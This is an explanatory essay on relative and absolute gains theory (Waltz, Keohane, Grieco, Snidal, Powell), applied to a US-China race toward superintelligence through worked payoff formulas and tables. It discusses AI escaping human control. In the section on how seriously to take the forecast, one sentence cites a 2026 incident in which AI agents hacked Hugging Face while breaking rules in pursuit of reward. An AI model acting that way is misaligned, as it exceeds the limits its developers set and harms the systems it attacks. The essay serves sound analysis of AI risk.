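# Relative gains and shared losses in the AI rivalry between great powers

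## What are the two fears, and what is a relative gain?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each has two reasons to fear it. The first is that its rival may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, and control it well enough to dominate everyone else. The second is that someone, whether the rival, a private company or the government's own laboratory, may build superintelligence that nobody controls. This would harm both countries, whoever built it.

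A government that worries mainly about its rival has reason to hurry, while one that worries mainly about control has reason to slow down, preferably together with the rival, since slowing down alone may give away the lead. Scholars of international relations have argued for more than four decades about a related question, whether states care more about becoming better off or about staying ahead of one another. Their debate began long before governments took superintelligence seriously, but it supplies most of the terms needed to discuss the AI question.

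### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain or loss is how much better or worse off a state becomes, whatever happens to others. A relative gain or loss is how much it moves ahead of or behind a particular rival. Suppose two states, A and B, each start with 100 units of wealth and security combined. The table shows four possible outcomes, with illustrative numbers. A's relative gain is its own change minus B's.

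| Outcome | A ends with | B ends with | A's absolute gain or loss | A's relative gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade pact that favours B | 110 | 125 | +10 | −15 |
| Trade pact that favours A | 104 | 101 | +4 | +3 |
| B builds superintelligence and controls it | 70 | 300 | −30 | −230 |
| Someone builds superintelligence that nobody controls | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

If A cares only about its own total, it should sign the pact that favours B, because 110 is more than 104. If it also cares a good deal about its standing against B, it may prefer the pact that gives it 104. A state's positional concern is the weight it gives to its standing, over and above its absolute outcome.

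In the lower half of the table the stakes are larger and the two measures disagree again. A should much prefer a victory for B to uncontrolled AI if it looks at its own total, but should prefer uncontrolled AI if it looks only at its standing relative to B, since ruin that falls equally on both sides leaves the gap between them at zero. Hardly anyone believes that a government considers only its relative standing. The open question is how much a state cares about it, and whether it cares enough to run a serious risk of uncontrolled AI in order to avoid a rival's victory.

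A lot depends on the figure of 70. If B used its lead to coerce or conquer A, A's relative loss would become an absolute one, and the two bad outcomes might be almost equally bad for A. Including that later harm in A's own total and again as positional concern would count it twice.

Controllable AI reliably does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so one country's success in controlling its systems would not necessarily reassure another. Controllable AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Analysts disagree over whether any lead in AI could grow that large.

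Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own goals and no human group can stop or correct them. An AI might harm people without malice, as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by consuming resources that they need. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill stands where someone wants to build a hydroelectric project.

### Where the dispute came from

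The modern argument starts with the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding work of neorealism. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions. States live in anarchy, which here means that no authority stands above them, and their main motive is to survive. Waltz concluded from these that states care about their position relative to one another. He argued that an insecure state considering a bargain has to ask who will gain more, not only whether both sides will gain, because the other side may later use its larger share to harm it.

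The same reasoning lies behind Waltz's advice against bandwagoning, in which a threatened state joins the state that threatens it and shares in its conquests. The joiner may gain new territory, but if its dangerous partner gains more, the joiner has put its survival at risk despite its absolute gain.

Waltz wrote that the first concern of states is "not to maximize power, but to maintain their positions in the system." States that try to dominate the rest usually provoke a coalition against themselves. In this version of neorealism, states fear a rival's AI mostly because they fear falling behind, and trying to dominate the world through superintelligence would be as unwise as earlier attempts by other means. Mearsheimer, also a realist, thinks Waltz's position is unstable. If some states behave recklessly, as Waltz believed they often do, sensible states cannot count on a coalition forming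 in time, so they have good reason to seek a large margin of power to protect themselves. Mearsheimer applied this argument to China's rise as early as 2009.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted the neorealist premise that states are self-interested and have no government above them, but argued that neorealism's pessimism about cooperation did not follow. His approach became known as neoliberal institutionalism, the theory that states mainly pursue absolute gains and that institutions can help them cooperate under anarchy. He defined cooperation as governments adjusting their policies to one another's preferences, which is necessary only when those policies would otherwise clash.

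Keohane relied on the Prisoners' Dilemma, a standard model in game theory. A prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days; if both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. Keohane concluded that a failure to cooperate does not prove that the parties' interests were incompatible. They may have lacked information or a way to rely on each other's promises, and international institutions can help with both.

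He acknowledged that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may therefore resist a mutually beneficial deal that helps others more. But the states in his model judge outcomes only by their own welfare. The cooperation he expected was also among the advanced market economies, most of them military allies. For both reasons, his argument applies less easily to the United States and China than its general form suggests.

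In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) replied that the institutionalists had misread anarchy and so underestimated how far it discourages cooperation. He acknowledged that both camps by then treated states as the main actors and as rational ones, but they disagreed about how the lack of a higher authority affects states. For the institutionalists, it meant above all that nobody enforces agreements, which makes cheating the chief obstacle to cooperation. For Grieco, it also meant that nobody protects a state from a partner that has grown stronger, and he included this worry in a formula for what states want from a deal. Perfect inspection would deal with cheating, but it would not reassure a state that expected its rival to gain more from the deal while keeping every promise.

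### Why AI is an unusual case

Keohane wrote about trade, money and oil, and the dispute that followed was mostly about how to divide gains. If a trade negotiation collapsed, both sides usually missed out on a gain, but they did not risk destruction. In the AI rivalry, the two sides compete for position, but both could also lose, so some arguments from the older dispute fit it badly.

One of these is the claim that all gains are relative. Miller (updated 2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, defends it with the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's argument that any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and that when two states divide it, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. This is persuasive for a disputed border. But in a catastrophe that destroyed both states, they would not be dividing anything, so the bottom row of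 the table cannot be described as a larger share for B.

Great powers have faced shared danger before, because a nuclear war would also be a loss for every side. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race to superintelligence. They regard two of them, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, as familiar from earlier arms races. They consider the third, losing control of the technology itself, to be new. That could happen without any state attacking another, and the project meant to deliver victory could cause it.

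In most contests, a state benefits when its rival fails. But if a rival builds superintelligence and fails to control it, everyone may suffer, and if the rival does control it, it may dominate. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, which gives each a reason to share methods of keeping AI safe. But a method that helps a rival control its AI may also make that AI more useful as an instrument of power.

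Both fears are also, in a sense, fears that anarchy will end. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that escaped superintelligence might take that place instead. Neorealists have always accepted that states will cooperate against a common threat, and Keohane saw no reason why mutual interests should be limited to alliances against an adversary. So even a strict neorealist could expect Washington and Beijing to cooperate against AI that threatened them both. The obstacle is that each government already faces a rival state, while the AI that might displace them both is still only predicted.

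Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it did not justify great confidence either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable. They also point to current systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such behaviour falls some way short of loss of control as defined above, but it shows capable systems acting against the limits their developers set.

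### What states fear and what they should fear

Whether the fear of a rival's AI outweighs the fear of uncontrolled AI is two questions. The descriptive question is which fear better explains what governments do, and what they would do if the two conflicted sharply. The normative question is which fear should guide them, given the likely consequences and judged by each state's own long-term interests. Someone who cares about humanity as a whole might apply a stricter standard, but the case for restraint is harder to dismiss if it holds even for a selfish state.

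The older dispute often confused how states behave with how they should behave. Waltz's theory looks like an account of how states behave, yet he held that they frequently ignore the logic of the balance of power and that the international system then punishes them. Imperial Germany and Nazi Germany both tried to dominate Europe, which he considered foolish. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory works best as a guide to what states should do. Miller, following the political scientist Robert Powell, finds that the descriptive debate was also confused. Much of the quarrel over whether states "pursue" absolute or relative gains was about which preferences to assume in a model, and observation cannot settle that choice. Powell proposed treating concern for relative gains as something to explain, which rises and falls with how dangerous a state's surroundings are. On that approach, evidence can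 address the descriptive question about AI.

Whether governments will race and whether racing is wise are separate questions. Evidence that they do race would not prove that racing is wise, and they might keep racing even if a sound argument showed it was suicidal. Waltz could assume that states would learn from each other's mistakes, because those that blundered lost power and others saw it happen. If a loss of control over AI ended human government everywhere, no state would be left to learn from the mistake.

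In the United States, talk of winning at AI is common. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate it. Meanwhile, many leading AI researchers have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

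China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously speaking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. That finding suits their argument against a race, and public conduct is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have reason to hide. They also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to stay ahead above all else would be unlikely to do.

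## How can concern for relative gains stop a deal that would benefit both sides?

A country can spend its gains from a trade deal on weapons instead of schools and hospitals, so Waltz thought an insecure state had to ask who would gain more. According to Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a state facing very unequal terms may prefer no trade at all, because the trade would shift the military balance against it in the long run.

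Between 1988 and 1993, several political scientists built formal models of concern for relative gains. They agreed that it could stop a deal, but disagreed about how often it would and whether it came from what states want or from the dangers around them.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote down the value that a state puts on a deal, which economists call its utility, U:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures positional concern, the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner pulls ahead cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

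Suppose a deal is worth 3 to state A and 5 to state B, and both get 0 without it. Each state values the deal at its own gain minus k times the other side's lead, where k is the weight it puts on relative gains. At k = 1, A values the deal at 3 − (1 × 2) = 1 and accepts it. At k = 2, A values it at 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 and refuses, although it gives up a gain of 3. The turning point is k = 1.5, which is A's gain divided by the gap. B accepts at any k because the gap is in its favour, so under this formula only the side that gains less ever has a reason to block a deal that benefits both.

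Grieco also made a stronger claim in words, that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula does not imply this. If a state expects 25 units for itself and 60 for its partner, it should refuse under the verbal rule. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, so it accepts. Under the formula, a gap of one unit would almost never stop a deal. Lieshout counted this mismatch against the formula, but the verbal rule looks weaker, since few people would expect a government to give up 25 units to deny a partner 26.

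Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco's formula compares a deal with zero, whereas a state compares it with what it expects to happen without the deal. A state that a common enemy is about to destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the example above, A refuses at k = 2 because −1 is less than 0. If both states would end up 10 units worse off without the deal, A would be choosing between −1 and −10, and it would sign. The value of an AI deal therefore depends heavily on what each government expects to happen if the race continues.

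Grieco's formula also doesn't match the kind of state he said he was describing. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he called states "defensive positionalists". He argued that all states watch their position because they fear that others will rise, and that only some want the top rank for its own sake. He rejected the political scientist Joanne Gowa's reading, in which a state may try to widen the difference between its own payoff and another's. But when W is smaller than V in his formula, the term in brackets turns negative, and the state gains extra utility for each unit of its lead. A purely defensive state would lose utility when it fell behind but gain no extra utility from being ahead.

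### What makes a state more sensitive

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to vary with the partner. He borrowed the idea of a security community, a group of states with real assurance that they will not fight one another, such as Norway and Sweden or Canada and the United States. k should be low inside such a group, but Lieshout notes that Grieco held it never falls to zero, even between allies. Waltz had already argued that even if neither side means any harm now, cooperation is harder because each is uncertain about what the other will intend later.

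Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on a longer version of Grieco's argument, lists other influences on sensitivity to gaps in gains. States are less sensitive when they are long-standing allies facing a common enemy, and more sensitive when they are in relative decline or when their partner could easily turn the gains into military strength. Lieshout added that a large difference in capabilities makes states less sensitive, which suggests that k should be highest between near equals.

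Grieco compared k with the "defense coefficient" in the mathematician Lewis Richardson's model of arms races. Richardson's coefficient measures one state's fear of another. The higher it is, the more firmly the state believes that it must match any increase in the other's weapons. The comparison suggests that k also measures fear and would be low for a government that felt safe.

These influences suggest a high k between the United States and China on AI, because the two countries belong to no common security community, lead the field, and can use the same systems in industry and the armed forces. According to notes on Grieco's article by the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), in *Grieco, Joseph. "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation"*, he expected little cooperation in exactly this situation, where industrial gains also help the military. Institutionalists expected more cooperation there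 because the absolute gains are larger. However, these influences indicate only whether k rises or falls, so we can't use them to determine whether it is 1 or 10.

Institutionalists thought the problem was much narrower than Grieco did. Keohane confined it to positional goods, and the political scientist Charles Lipson confined it to security relations between states. The disagreement was important when the subject was tariffs, but it matters less for advanced AI, which a government could easily treat as a security issue.

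### Balanced gains and side payments

Grieco thought cooperation was still possible. If unequal gains are the obstacle, the partners can change the terms to make the gains more equal, or the side that gains more can compensate the other.

The examples in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* come mostly from Europe. Plans for an economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 as Britain, France, Ireland and Italy came to believe that they bore too much of the burden and West Germany got too much of the benefit. The European Monetary System, which followed, spread gains and losses more evenly, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join. Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, which helped draw Norway towards a proposed Nordic economic union. To try to ease American complaints about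 the cost of defending it, West Germany used programmes that reduced what the United States spent in foreign currency on its forces there.

A small side payment can persuade A to sign. Take the same deal, worth 3 to A and 5 to B, with k at 2, and suppose B transfers an amount t to A. A now receives 3 + t and B keeps 5 − t, so the gap shrinks by 2t. A's utility becomes −1 + 5t, so A will sign if t is above 0.2. However large k is, B never has to transfer more than 1 unit, because that leaves each side with 4 and closes the gap.

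Concern for relative gains stops deals mainly when compensation is difficult, either because the two sides cannot agree on how to measure what each is getting or because the side that is ahead has nothing to give that would close the gap. Knowt lists the "politics of metrics", meaning how states settle on a common measure of gains, as a subject that Grieco left for later research. Both difficulties are severe with AI. There is no agreed unit for measuring a lead, and money would not restore a military balance unless the recipient could buy comparable capabilities with it.

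Grieco's other remedy was flexibility, such as clauses that let a partner withdraw or renegotiate if the gains become too lopsided. A state that worries about unequal gains wants to be able to leave, so these clauses can make it more willing to enter, although they also weaken the agreement. Institutionalists tend to favour lasting commitments instead, because a state that expects to deal with its partner for years has more to lose by cheating.

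Grieco looked for evidence in the codes on non-tariff trade barriers that governments had agreed in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979. The European Community cooperated well on customs valuation, where it was content with its share of the gains. It resisted fuller application of the codes on technical standards and government purchasing because it expected the United States to gain more, although both codes were already bringing it large benefits. This was a hard test for Grieco's theory, since concern for relative gains should be weakest among wealthy allies. But governments also haggle over market access because their own producers press them to, and in a trade dispute between allies that motive is hard to tell apart from fear of a stronger partner. He proposed an equally hard test for institutionalists, looking for cooperation in military relations between East and West.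 The record of rivals facing shared dangers comes closer to that second test.

### How positional concern changes the game

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined how concern for relative gains changes the strategic situation as a whole, beyond a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He found that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states and gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoners' Dilemma. But the concern has a much smaller effect if absolute gains alone do not already make the situation a Prisoners' Dilemma.

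Suppose two states can each cooperate or compete, and each would do best in absolute terms if both cooperated. The last column gives the results of Grieco's formula with k set to 1.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's utility at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compete | Cooperate | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Compete | Compete | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Compete | 1 | 3 | −1 |

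If A cares only about its own payoff, it should cooperate when it trusts B to cooperate, because 4 is more than 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side needs only to be confident that the other will cooperate. If A also values the gap between its payoff and B's, competing against a cooperative partner is worth 5 to A, while cooperating is worth only 4. A now does better by competing whatever B does. If B reasons the same way, both compete and end with 2 each. The states are now in a Prisoners' Dilemma, although nothing about the outside world has changed.

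In this example, the change happens once k passes 0.5. If mutual cooperation were worth 10 to each side and the other payoffs stayed the same, k would have to pass 3.5. So the more two states would lose by failing to cooperate, the more they must care about relative gains before they compete. This fits Snidal's finding that concern for relative gains matters less when the absolute payoffs do not already favour cheating.

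A defensive state would behave differently in the same table. It would get no extra utility from being ahead, so competing against a cooperative partner would still be worth only 3 to it, and it would still prefer mutual cooperation however high its k was. But the more it fears falling behind, the worse the outcome in the bottom row, where it cooperates while the other side competes, and the more confidence it needs before taking that risk. Two defensive states can therefore reach cooperation through assurance, whereas two states that value dominance need something that makes competing less profitable. A government preparing to negotiate over AI would want to know which kind of rival it had, but the rival has a strong incentive to present itself as defensive.

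Deadlock is worse than a Prisoners' Dilemma. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual competition, but in deadlock at least one of them would rather have no cooperation at all. In the deal worth 3 to A and 5 to the other side, A is in that position once k exceeds 1.5. Monitoring and penalties can help with a Prisoners' Dilemma, but they do nothing to resolve deadlock.

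### More than two states

Snidal's best-known result is that concern for relative gains matters less as the number of states grows. Suppose a third state, C, takes no part in the deal between A and B and gains nothing. A falls 2 units further behind B but moves 3 units ahead of C. If A gives both rivals equal weight, the deal improves its standing, because it gains 3 units while they gain an average of 2.5. At k = 2, A's utility is 3 − 2(2.5 − 3) = 4, compared with −1 when B was the only rival. With more outsiders the average falls further, and the concern that stopped the deal becomes a reason to sign it, since a state that stays out will fall behind those that cooperate.

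Grieco had also thought that more partners might help, because they make it less likely that the gains will favour one rival, whereas institutionalists usually preferred small groups, in which cheating is easier to notice. But Grieco did not accept that the effect was as large as Snidal claimed. Mosher (2003) did not accept this either, and argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that such analysis depends on two unstated, inaccurate assumptions.

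The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If A instead gives B nine tenths of the weight and C one tenth, its rivals' weighted gain is 4.5, and A will refuse the deal at any k above 2. With no third state, A refused at any k above 1.5, so adding C makes very little difference. A government that sees one country as its only serious rival will therefore judge the deal much as it would if only two states existed.

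That seems to better describe the contest over advanced AI, in which the United States and China lead and others follow. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most important actors. His more hopeful result would start to apply if several followers came close enough to the two leaders to worry them both.

Even then, outsiders might not make joint restraint easier. In his argument, they encourage a deal because the partners pull ahead of them. Under an agreement to slow AI development, the two leaders would instead hold back while countries outside the agreement caught up. Each additional capable outsider would give the leaders another reason to refuse, unless they could bring it into the agreement or prevent it from profiting. The same third countries could thus encourage a deal to share the benefits of AI and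 discourage one to limit its development.

### Powell's two-period model

Grieco and Snidal both include concern for relative gains in the state's utility, but Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, leaves it out. The states in his model interact over two periods and care only about how much they have in absolute terms at the end. What one state gains in the first period may affect its chances if it uses force later. Powell can therefore ask whether states that do not care at all about relative standing would sometimes act as if they did.

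The following example is simpler than a full model but uses the same reasoning. In the first period, A and B can make the same deal as before, worth 3 to A and 5 to B, or get nothing. In the second period, they split 10 units equally if they remain at peace, but either may attack instead. The winner of a war takes all 10, and each side suffers losses from the fighting.

Without a deal, the two are equally strong and each has an even chance of winning a war. An attacker could expect 5 units minus the cost of the war, less than the 5 it would receive in peace, so neither attacks. With the deal, B has 2 more units than A. Suppose this raises B's chance of victory to 80 per cent. B can then expect 8 units from a war, minus its cost, so whether it attacks depends on how high that cost is.

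| | No deal | Deal, war costs each side 1 | Deal, war costs each side 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain in the first period | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B's expected payoff from attacking | Less than 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Does B attack? | No | Yes | No |
| A's expected payoff in the second period | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A's total | 5 | 4 | 8 |

When war would use up few units, A foresees that B will attack and refuses a deal that would have given A 3 units. A refuses because the deal would leave it with 4 units in the end instead of 5, not because it objects to B being richer. When war would use up 4 units, B gains nothing by attacking, and A accepts the same unequal terms because it will end with 8. In this example, the deal becomes possible once war would use up at least 3 units.

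B would like to promise not to attack. If A believed the promise, B would end with 10 units instead of 5, and A with 8. But in the case where war costs 1 unit, B can expect 12 by breaking its promise after the deal, and no higher authority can make B keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Better information does not solve it, because A already knows exactly what B will do. Miller complains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that neorealists and institutionalists both failed to work out what such problems look like in practice. Neorealists blamed these problems on the lack of a higher authority, but that lack is constant, so it cannot explain why states cooperate only some of the time.

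A could end up just as badly off without a war. Because war costs 1, A could expect only 1 unit from fighting. If B threatened to attack unless it got 9 of the 10 units, A would do no better by resisting, and it would again end with 4. An observer would see a peaceful relationship and might conclude that A had been foolish to worry.

In this example, A's concern about relative gains comes from its circumstances, above all from what a stronger rival could do with its advantage. When war costs 1, the deal leaves A 1 unit worse off than no deal, which matches Grieco's formula at k = 2. When war costs 4, the deal leaves A 3 units better off, as if k were 0. A's preferences are the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only that A had turned down a profitable deal, and knew nothing of the second period, might say that A disliked seeing B get ahead.

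For this reason, Powell could treat many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism as special cases of a single model. States behave largely as neorealists expect when using force would do them little harm and an early lead decides the outcome, but they can accept unequal gains, as institutionalists expect, when force would do them too much harm to be worth using.

A large enough relative gain can also remove the threat of retaliation that would otherwise deter cheating. Institutionalists often point out that states meet repeatedly, so one that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. In Miller's example, two players each lose 5 in a round when both cheat and only 1 when both cooperate, so over three rounds they each lose 15 or 3. This calculation assumes that both players survive into the later rounds. If cheating in the first round makes one player strong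 enough to eliminate the other, nobody is left to retaliate, and Miller argues that the game is then no longer a Prisoners' Dilemma. A secret AI programme would be such a case if it could produce a decisive strategic advantage before the other side found out.

If k were a fixed preference, negotiators would have to keep the gains equal. If it comes from the danger of attack, as in Powell's approach, the two sides can also make unequal gains tolerable by increasing an attacker's losses or reducing its chance of success. Equal gains still help, since an even split in the example would leave B with no better chance in a war. In AI policy, defences that hold up against a technically superior rival would support cooperation, provided that the rival did not see them as preparation for an attack.

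### The cost of staying armed

In Powell's model, A can only accept or refuse the deal. Real states can also accept it and then spend some of the proceeds on protecting themselves. Fearon built an account of anarchy around this option in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). He argues that anarchy is costly even if no war ever comes, because states must arm, and what they spend on weapons is no longer available for anything else.

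A state may also have a high k simply because offsetting a rival's advantage is expensive. Suppose A can cancel the danger from each unit of B's lead by spending an amount m on arms. The deal still brings A 3 units, but it leaves B 2 units ahead, so A must spend 2m to stay as safe as before and keeps 3 − 2m. This is Grieco's formula with m in place of k. If m is half a unit, A keeps 2 units and signs. If m is 2 units, the deal is worth −1 to A, and A refuses.

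Arming also helps explain how two defensive states can end up worse off even if neither cheats. A's extra weapons restore its safety, but B cannot be sure that A will use them only in defence, and may arm in reply. Both then spend more to be as secure as they were at the start. If governments treat AI as a kind of armament, failing to cooperate costs them this extra spending, on top of the risk of losing control.

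### The exchange of 1993

Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument when he should have confronted it. Snidal replied with an additional proof that his result on the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher's article ten years later suggests that the reply did not settle the dispute.

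Grieco was less critical of Powell, whose model he called constructive, but he thought it left out important further reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. One possible reason is that a partner that has grown stronger can cut off supplies, win over allies or set technical standards without threatening to attack. In the numerical example, A has nothing to fear once war costs 3 or more, but a real state in that position might still have to give way in one dispute after another. A high cost of war removes the danger of conquest but leaves much of this pressure in place. How serious the pressure is depends on whether the losses would grow over time or stay within limits the state could tolerate.

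In his answer, Powell discussed method, specifically what scholars gain by assuming different preferences and what they gain by keeping preferences fixed and varying the constraints. He and Snidal presented their work as part of a theory that would draw on both realism and institutionalism and pay close attention to context. By then, nobody in the exchange was defending the simple claim that states pursue one kind of gain and ignore the other.

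### What to look for in the case of AI

If a government refuses a deal that would benefit it because the rival would gain more, Grieco's formula gives a minimum value for k. Turning down 3 units because the rival would get 5, for example, implies that k is at least 1.5. Surveys can offer citizens the same kind of choice. Neither method shows where the concern comes from. A government might refuse because it dislikes being second, or because it expects the gap to harm it later.

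Snidal's result depends less on how many countries have AI programmes than on how many of them either leader regards as a serious rival, and how quickly those rivals could catch up if the leaders slowed down. A follower five years behind hardly affects the leaders' decision, but one six months behind could make them refuse to slow down, or give them a common interest in bringing it into an agreement.

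Powell's condition deserves the most weight because it helps to explain the size of k as well as its effects. The condition concerns whether a state ahead in AI could use its lead to attack or coerce the other without suffering unacceptable losses. That depends on weapons, defences and time, and evidence on AI can help to answer it. The condition also helps to distinguish a desire for status from a fear of harm. If governments mainly fear what a rival could do to them, their resistance to unequal deals should weaken as the losses an attacker would suffer increase. If their resistance stays just as strong when the rival cannot exploit its lead, they want to be ahead for some other reason.

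## How bad must a shared catastrophe be to outweigh the fear of losing?

Grieco devised his formula, U = V − k(W − V), for deals in which both sides gain, but it also works for losses. Suppose AI that nobody controls harms each of two states by an amount X. Then their payoffs, V and W, both equal −X. Neither side leads, so U = −X no matter how much the state cares about its relative position, k.

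Now suppose that the rival builds controllable AI and uses it to dominate, so that the rival gains D and the other state loses D. The rival's lead is then 2D, so the losing state's utility is U = −D − k(2D) = −(1 + 2k)D. A state with k = 0 counts defeat as a loss of D, and one with k = 1 counts it as a loss of 3D. Positional concern therefore increases the fear of defeat but not the fear of a shared catastrophe. It also makes victory more attractive, because by the same arithmetic winning is worth (1 + 2k)D.

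This holds only if the catastrophe hurts both sides equally. If one state lost X and its rival lost half as much, the first state's utility would be −(1 + 0.5k)X, so concern about relative position would add to its fear of the catastrophe as well as its fear of losing. Human extinction would hurt both equally, but a smaller disaster, such as an AI system crippling power grids, might not.

### When racing pays

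The numbers in this example are invented. States A and B each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If neither races, nothing changes. If only one races, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and otherwise the two are equally likely to win.

| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected utility |
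|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0% | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 10% | −0.1X + 0.9(1 + 2k)D |
| Hold back | Race | 10% | −0.1X − 0.9(1 + 2k)D |
| Race | Race | 20% | −0.2X |

In the last row, A's hope of victory and fear of defeat cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe. If B is racing, A does better by racing too when −0.2X > −0.1X − 0.9(1 + 2k)D, which simplifies to X < 9(1 + 2k)D.

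Suppose the catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat in absolute terms, so X = 10D. A state with k = 0 holds back because its threshold is 9D, even though this gives its rival a 90 per cent chance of winning. A state with k = 0.25 races because its threshold is 13.5D. A k of 0.25 is a mild positional concern, far below the 1.5 needed to stop the earlier deal worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other.

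The threshold is the same if B holds back, because A's racing adds ten percentage points of risk in that case too. Two states with k = 0 would therefore both hold back without a treaty. Two states with k = 0.25 would be in a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both race and each expects to lose 2D, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

A's decision depends on how much risk its own racing adds, so the total risk can be very high without deterring it. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if only B races and q the chance if both do. A races against a racing rival when X < (1 + 2k)D × (1 − p)/(q − p). If p is 50 per cent and q is 51 per cent, A races unless X exceeds 50(1 + 2k)D, even though catastrophe is more likely than not. If p is 1 per cent and q is 21 per cent, the threshold falls to about 5(1 + 2k)D, although the total risk is much lower. A government could accept every warning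 about the danger of superintelligence and still race if it thought its rival would create nearly all of the risk anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing would itself add substantially to catastrophic risks, which would lower the threshold.

If its rival is racing, a state that ranks domination equal to extinction will race too, at any risk short of certainty, even 99 per cent. Holding back would lose it X whether the rival succeeds or fails, while racing gives it some chance of a better outcome. With X = 10D, a state ranks domination equal to extinction when k is 4.5.

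### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how bad the catastrophe must be before A holds back against a racing rival.

| Assumption | Threshold at k = 0 | Threshold at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 9D | 13.5D |
| A's racing adds 5 percentage points of risk | 18D | 27D |
| A's racing adds 20 percentage points of risk | 4.5D | 6.75D |
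| A has only one chance in four of winning | 5D | 7.5D |
| A gets no extra utility from being ahead | 9D | 11.5D |

Halving or doubling the added risk has the largest effect. A's odds of winning also matter, because a state that is far behind would probably lose anyway and so gives up less by holding back.

The last row describes a defensive state. With X = 10D and k = 0.25, it still races against a racing rival. But if its rival holds back, winning the race is worth only D to it, and X exceeds its threshold of 9D, so it holds back too. As in the earlier assurance game, two such states can avoid a race if each trusts the other to hold back.

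The illustration also assumes that utility changes linearly with gains and losses, that a race always ends in either catastrophe or one side's victory, and that both governments know the odds. It assigns joint restraint a value of zero, which leaves out the benefits advanced AI might bring and the chance that a third country builds it instead.

### What published models find

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first, and finds that extra enmity between them can make disaster more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that when the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Enmity in these models plays much the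 same role as k.

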